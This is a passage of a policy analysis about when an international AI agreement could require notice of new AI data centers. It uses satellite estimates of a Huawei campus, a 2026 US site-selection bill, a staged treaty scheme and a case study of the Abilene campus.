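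Cottier and Bye estimated from the cooling equipment that four buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power. They also found signs that three of the buildings were running. Water vapor appeared above at least one cooling tower at one building, and some fans had colored "ghosts" in the images, which indicate moving blades. Cars were parked outside another building.

Epoch AI could not see how many racks were full. For the lower power figures in its directory, it assumed that about 76 percent were in use, the reported rate for the whole Horinger New Area. It could not see the chips either, so it inferred the types from Huawei's sales over time, assuming four months between sale and deployment. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the less powerful 910B.

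The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If the threshold had been 100,000, other states could not have been confident whether the working site was covered. They could have been much more confident that it was far smaller than SpaceX's Colossus 2, which has about 14 times as much capacity.

The start dates are also approximate. On March 5, 2026, Building 4 still had a crane above it and did not seem to be fully operational. It was fully operational by May 12, so it reached that point sometime in those 68 days. The equivalent period for Building 5 was 98 days. Other states could not have proved from this evidence that a notification was a few weeks late.

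Outsiders couldn't tell from the images who was using the chips or what for. Cottier and Bye think the campus probably serves a range of users, although Huawei's documents suggest much of it specializes in AI.

### If every chip were tracked

Supporters of a late trigger could argue that an empty building is harmless. If inspectors followed every AI chip from the factory, nobody could fill a data center without their knowledge, and the treaty body could refuse a delivery until it had arranged monitoring. Companies would also not have to reveal sites they might never build. This could work fairly well for a state that follows the rules, if the treaty body had enough inspectors to avoid long delays.

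The late trigger and the tracking system would fail together, because a site full of untracked chips would produce neither a transfer notice nor an entry in the register. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and one million H100 chips into China. Even the low figure exceeds Horinger's estimated capacity. Under a construction rule, failing to report a large building would be a breach even if its chips were untracked.

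Empty buildings also shorten the time a state needs to break an agreement. Under MIRI's draft, a government could finish a site, connect its power and test its cooling without declaring the site. To cheat, it could then move chips there from declared facilities. Inspectors might notice within hours that the chips were missing, but at the speeds in MIRI's table, 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the training limit on the first day they ran.

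## Notice in stages, and rules that use several milestones

An agreement doesn't have to rely on one milestone. It can combine several, so that one makes up for the weaknesses of another.

### Three ways to combine milestones

One design lists several events and starts the duty at whichever comes first. If the events fall on dates *t*<sub>1</sub> to *t*<sub>n</sub>, and the rule allows a filing period *F*, then

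deadline = min(*t*<sub>1</sub>, …, *t*<sub>n</sub>) + *F*

Adding an event to the list can bring the deadline forward but never push it back. A developer that wants to notify late has to postpone, disguise or skip every event on the list. Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If the list includes options on land, for example, the treaty body will receive a notice for every site on which a developer takes an option, however firm the other events are.

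Another design sets the deadline a fixed period *D* before one event, at *t* − *D*. The Euratom rule, which requires notice three months before the first supplier contracts, works this way, and so did the original Code 3.1. The developer has to forecast the event's date to know when notice is due. If it is ready sooner than it expected, it must either wait or break the rule.

An agreement can also require several notices, each firmer than the last, as the project advances. Nuclear safeguards already do this in part, since states send preliminary information when somebody decides to build and detailed questionnaires later. In the invented example of 100 land options and 25 deliveries of cooling equipment, a treaty body notified at both points would open 100 short files but send inspectors to only 25 sites, which it would by then have known about for roughly two years.

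### The 2026 site selection bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) is a bill that would count a notice period back from a list of events. It would apply to any company that intends to establish, operate or own an AI data center. At least 180 days before the developer takes a "definitive step" toward the data center, the company would have to tell local elected officials and the public where the site is, what resources it needs and how it would affect the environment.

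A definitive step is an "overt, verifiable action" that shows a significant financial or legal commitment. The bill lists five kinds, and the table shows which projects each would cover and how a developer might try to avoid it.

| Definitive step | What it catches | Possible way around it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding purchase, long lease or option on land zoned or designated for an AI data center | Developers that option land instead of buying it | Sign before anyone zones or designates the land |
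| Binding agreement with a utility for high-voltage power | Companies that already own their site | Generate power on the site |
| Substantial site work, such as grading or excavation | Developers that do the work themselves | Convert an existing building |
| Final site plan application, or receipt of critical environmental permits | Developers that seek approvals before signing contracts | File only preliminary plans |
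| Non-cancelable orders for generators, chillers and similar equipment | Conversions that need new power or cooling | Add a cancellation clause |

Each of these workarounds is easy on its own, but a developer would have to use them all at once. For example, an off-grid site still needs generators, and a company that converts a factory may still need a new power contract. The list is also not exhaustive, so a court could decide that an order with a token cancellation clause was still a significant commitment.

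The bill's definitions also cover expansions, retrofits and leased buildings, so it could apply to a factory conversion like xAI's or to Microsoft's additions in Mount Pleasant. Companies that share a project must issue one joint disclosure, and each is liable for the whole disclosure, so a tenant could not shift the blame to a shell company that had no money to pay a penalty. A treaty would need to add a size threshold, since the bill could apply to part of a single building.

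### Notice before the first commitment

Some events on the list happen very early, and the bill sets its notice deadline by counting back from them. Suppose a developer wants to sign an option on July 1, 2027, for farmland already designated for an AI data center. It would have to announce the location by January 2, when the owner could still raise the price or sell to a rival. The bill also requires an independent environmental analysis, so the developer would have to pay for a study of land it might never control.

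During those 180 days, the only difference between a company that must disclose and one that need not is that the first intends to build. Outsiders can't see that intention, so nobody can enforce the duty at the time. A company that plans in secret for years but never takes a definitive step breaks no rule. A breach becomes visible only afterwards, when somebody finds a dated step that wasn't announced 180 days ahead.

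This is a less serious problem for a treaty than it might seem, because investigators would only have to prove when the company took the step and when it gave notice, not when it formed its intention. They could also discover the breach long before the chips arrived. At Abilene, the land clearing on May 31, 2024, would have counted as a definitive step even if nothing earlier did, so disclosure would have been due by December 3, 2023, about 22 months before Building 1 was in full operation. If Crusoe had disclosed nothing, satellite images could have exposed the breach about 16 months before full operation. But by then other states would have lost the months in which they could object before the developer had committed much money.

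The bill has made little progress. Representative LaMonica McIver, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on April 23, 2026, with eight co-sponsors, and the House referred it to the Committee on Energy and Commerce. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 8488* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill is also meant to help local communities, not to control arms. *McIver Introduces Bill to Stop Surprise AI Data Center Development* (2026), from Rep. LaMonica McIver's office, gives the example of a $1.8 billion project in Kenilworth, New Jersey, which some people living 200 yards away say they learned about from social media. Companies would not have to disclose how many AI chips they planned to install or who would use them. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the bill as a consumer protection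 rule against companies, which would be of little use against a government that built its own site in secret. But foreign governments could read the press releases like anybody else.

### A staged scheme for a treaty

A treaty could provide early warning without requiring a public announcement so soon. The table sets out one possible scheme that uses all three designs, with illustrative periods.

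| Notice | Deadline | Contents | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 30 days after the developer of a planned AI data center both controls the site and has enough power or has applied for it | Region, planned capacity, expected opening, any alternative sites | Treaty body only |
| Firm | 30 days after binding commitments reach five percent of the expected cost or land clearing begins, whichever comes first | Exact location, owner, developer, power source, timetable for each phase | All member states, in confidence |
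| Confirmation | 60 days before each building receives permanent power or AI chips, whichever comes first | Number and type of chips, operator, main users | All member states, in confidence |

The scheme would also bar the owner from running AI chips until 180 days after the firm notice. That matches the six months the earlier examples allowed for other states to respond.

Developers would have to update a notice when the planned capacity or opening date changed substantially. Such changes are common. Crusoe's July 2024 announcement said that Abilene would come online "in the coming months", but the first building took 14 months. Building permits listed March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth buildings, but these were still not online in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI estimates that they came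 online in late May.

A developer that gave up a project would have to withdraw its notice and name anyone who had taken over the site. For example, OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, and Microsoft took up an adjacent site. Under this rule, the treaty body would have needed to transfer the file to Microsoft instead of closing it. Early notices would lapse after a year unless the developer renewed them. Firm notices would stay in force while a project was paused.

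### Too many notices

Most early notices would probably concern sites that never open. *Map shows where permitting bill could spur new data centers* (Gibbs, 2026) cites Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures showing 32.2 gigawatts of proposed data center capacity in Pennsylvania, compared with 1.5 gigawatts in operation. If developers eventually built a quarter of the proposed capacity, early notices would cover three gigawatts that were never built for each gigawatt that was.

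The number of notices depends heavily on what counts as a proposal. The same laboratory counted 30.2 gigawatts of proposals in Texas, but at about the same time ERCOT had received requests for roughly 427 gigawatts for data centers, 14 times as much. The early notice in the table therefore requires control of a site as well as a power request.

Even serious developers look at more sites than they use. In March 2025, Crusoe had more than 1.6 gigawatts in operation or under construction and another 10 gigawatts or more in development, according to insideHPC. Local opposition also stops or slows projects after developers have announced them. Data Center Watch counted at least 75 projects, worth $130 billion, that were blocked or delayed in the first three months of 2026, according to GlobeSt's *Community resistance drives new data center legislation* (2026). The count combines blocked projects,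 whose notices would have to be withdrawn, with delayed ones, whose notices would only have to be updated.

These false alarms would be a small burden if an early notice did not lead to an inspection. The number of sites gives a rough idea of the paperwork. In September 2026, Epoch AI tracked 86 sites with an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. If the remaining sites were of similar size, there would be about 195 in all. They are probably smaller on average, so the total is likely to be higher, though many would fall below a treaty's threshold.

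Suppose 70 covered facilities opened each year, and developers sent three notices and two updates for each. Suppose also that developers abandoned four projects for every one they finished, and sent an early notice and a withdrawal for each abandoned project. The treaty body would receive 350 + 560 = 910 messages a year, or about four each working day. A small office could handle that. Inspecting 70 new facilities a year would take far more people, but any agreement that relied on inspections would need them.

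The workload would grow quickly as the threshold fell. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a rule for all data centers above about 5 megawatts would cover hundreds or thousands of sites. Phased campuses would also add to the workload, since Abilene alone would need eight confirmations.

### Developers that file late

The early notice depends largely on good faith, since a developer could skip it and claim that the project only took shape when digging began. Satellite images make the firm notice easier to enforce.

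The 180-day wait gives developers a reason to file on time. If Crusoe had sent its firm notice only when the first racks arrived in June 2025, the chips in Building 1 could not have run until December, almost three months after the building actually became fully operational. If hardware loses about $430 million in value per gigawatt each month, that delay would have cost roughly $130 million for a 103-megawatt building.

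A daily fine would make lateness more expensive. *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water* (Edwards, 2026) describes the Data Center Oversight Act, introduced in October 2026. The act would have a federal agency collect and publish information on existing and proposed data centers, and companies that did not report would face fines of up to $1 million a day. At Abilene, a firm notice in mid-June 2025 would have been about 350 days late, so the maximum fine would have been about $350 million. That is substantial, at about 9% of the $3.9 billion that Epoch AI estimates Building 1 cost, including chips. A company in a close race might still pay the fine, but would probably find it harder to accept losing months of computing.

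Neither measure would deter a government that expected nobody to find its site.

### Leaked locations

A list of future AI data centers would help rivals, saboteurs and military planners. The Daily Caller News Foundation reports that investors have warned of domestic terrorism against such sites. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information.

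States have exchanged more dangerous lists than those of AI data centers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* points out that the 1991 START I treaty, which limited American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams for all declared strategic arms. The precedent is encouraging but not exact, because START I had two parties at first, while an AI agreement might have dozens, and a leak becomes more likely as more people have access.

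Secrecy matters most before groundbreaking, since anyone with satellite images can find a large site later. That is why the early notice in the table gives only a region. If the treaty body also wanted proof that the state had a particular site in mind, it could use a cryptographic method that does not reveal the site:

1. The state combines the exact coordinates with a long random number.
2. It runs both through a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code and is practically impossible to reverse.
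3. It sends the treaty body only the code, which the body dates and stores.
4. When the firm notice is due, the state reveals the coordinates and the random number, and the treaty body repeats the calculation to check that the code matches.

Without the random number, a computer could work out the location by trying each of the roughly one billion 100-meter squares in the United States until one produced the right code. A state could submit codes for many places and later reveal only the convenient one, so the treaty would have to limit the number of codes per project and require the state to reveal them all eventually. Until the state revealed the locations, the codes would not help the treaty body identify a suspicious clearing, although it could ask the state whether one of the codes matched that clearing.

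### Conversions that skip stages

Bitcoin miners could convert their buildings without going through most of the listed events, because they already have land, electricity and some cooling. NBC DFW describes Lancium and Crusoe as two of many miners moving into AI. Factories can also have what a data center needs. Epoch AI says the planned Stargate data center in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably draw grid power through a substation that already serves a Foxconn plant.

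Even specialists can identify the wrong buildings. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five data centers from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site after an industry expert said they were not the ones Meta had retrofitted, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Interior work can leave some record, though not necessarily where a treaty body would look. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025), a filing under the state's accessibility rules, describes a $180 million plan to fit out an office and data hall inside an existing shell in Abilene. The project was registered on December 17, 2025, 16 weeks before the planned start of work and 18 months before planned completion.

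If a project skips a stage, a staged scheme could make every overdue notice due at the next listed event. For conversions, the events that trigger the firm notice should include installing liquid cooling or new power equipment for AI chips. The 180-day wait would then run from that notice. If xAI had sent the notice on the first day of its reported 122-day conversion in Memphis, it would have had to wait 58 days after finishing the conversion before running the chips.

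If a conversion needed no new cooling or power equipment, the scheme would still miss it until 60 days before the chips arrived. The firm notice and the confirmation would then come at the same time, and the 180-day wait would probably leave some of the chips idle.

### Four rules applied to Abilene

The table compares four simpler rules using the first building at Abilene. One would require notice at the decision to build, as modified Code 3.1 does, and another three months before the first supplier contract, as the Euratom rule does. The other two would require it at groundbreaking and at energization. All except the contract rule allow a month for filing. Because several dates are uncertain, the table shows the date a strict inspector might use and a later one that a reluctant developer might defend.

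| Rule | Strict date of the event | Months of warning | Later date | Months of warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | May 31, 2024, at the latest (estimated) | 15 or more | January 2025 (estimated) | 7 |
| Three months before the first supplier contract | May 31, 2024, at the latest (estimated) | 19 or more | December 2024 | 12 |
| Groundbreaking | May 31, 2024 (estimated from satellite images) | 15 | September 2024 | 11 |
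| Energization | June 2025 (estimated) | 2 | September 2025 | −1 |

The decision has the widest range of possible dates. Somebody must have committed money before the land clearing, and a tenant was probably looking for space even earlier. In Madrona's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence*, Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, mentions a request for proposals for the first 100 megawatts but gives no date. But Crusoe could have argued that the decision was not final until the financing closed. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025) reported the closing of the joint venture, along with a $2.3 billion construction loan, in January 2025, a month after the first shell was complete.

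The contract rule gives the most warning whichever date is used. The strict date assumes that Crusoe had hired a contractor by the time land clearing began. If its own crews did the work instead, the deadline under the Euratom rule would be the same. The later date is the date of the first known turbine order and would apply if only equipment orders counted. Outsiders could not have seen either contract when Crusoe signed it.

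For groundbreaking, the later date is the start of vertical construction, which Cleanview puts in September 2024. A rule that explicitly counted land clearing would rule out that date. It would also need to specify the purpose of the work, because this was not the first groundbreaking on the campus. EnergyTech's *Lancium breaks ground on company's Abilene Clean Campus* describes an earlier one, for a site of more than 1,000 acres with Bitcoin miners among the prospective partners. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene (2021), the campus would start at 200 megawatts and could expand to over a gigawatt, so a rule based on power alone might have covered it years before anyone announced an AI data center there.

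Crusoe (2025) says that workers energized the first two buildings within a year of starting construction in June 2024, which points to energization by June 2025. Cleanview's project profile gives a date of September, which would have put the notice a month after Building 1 was in full operation.

If other states needed six months to respond, the strict dates would leave at least nine months of useful warning under the decision rule, at least 13 under the contract rule, nine under the groundbreaking rule and −4 under the energization rule. The later dates would leave one, six, five and −7 months, respectively. All these figures could be up to three months too high, because they count the months until Building 1 was fully operating. Racks began to arrive in June, and when Crusoe declared the first phase live, it said the campus had already started running early training work.

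A permit rule might also give earlier notice than the January 2025 application in Cleanview's project profile suggests. Cleanview reports that Crusoe filed for a permit for a 360-megawatt power plant in about August 2024, five months before the Stargate announcement, and received it six days after filing. The January 2025 application may have been a separate one. The August filing would have come 13 months before full operation instead of eight, but still after the land clearing.

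Under the staged scheme, the due date for Crusoe's early notice would have depended on when it signed its lease, which is unknown. If the threshold counted planned capacity, its firm notice would have been due by June 30, 2024. Its confirmation for Building 1 would have been due in about April 2025, two months before the racks arrived. Crusoe would also have had to file an update for the six later buildings by early 2025, since Lochmiller says work on them started that February, a month before Crusoe announced it.
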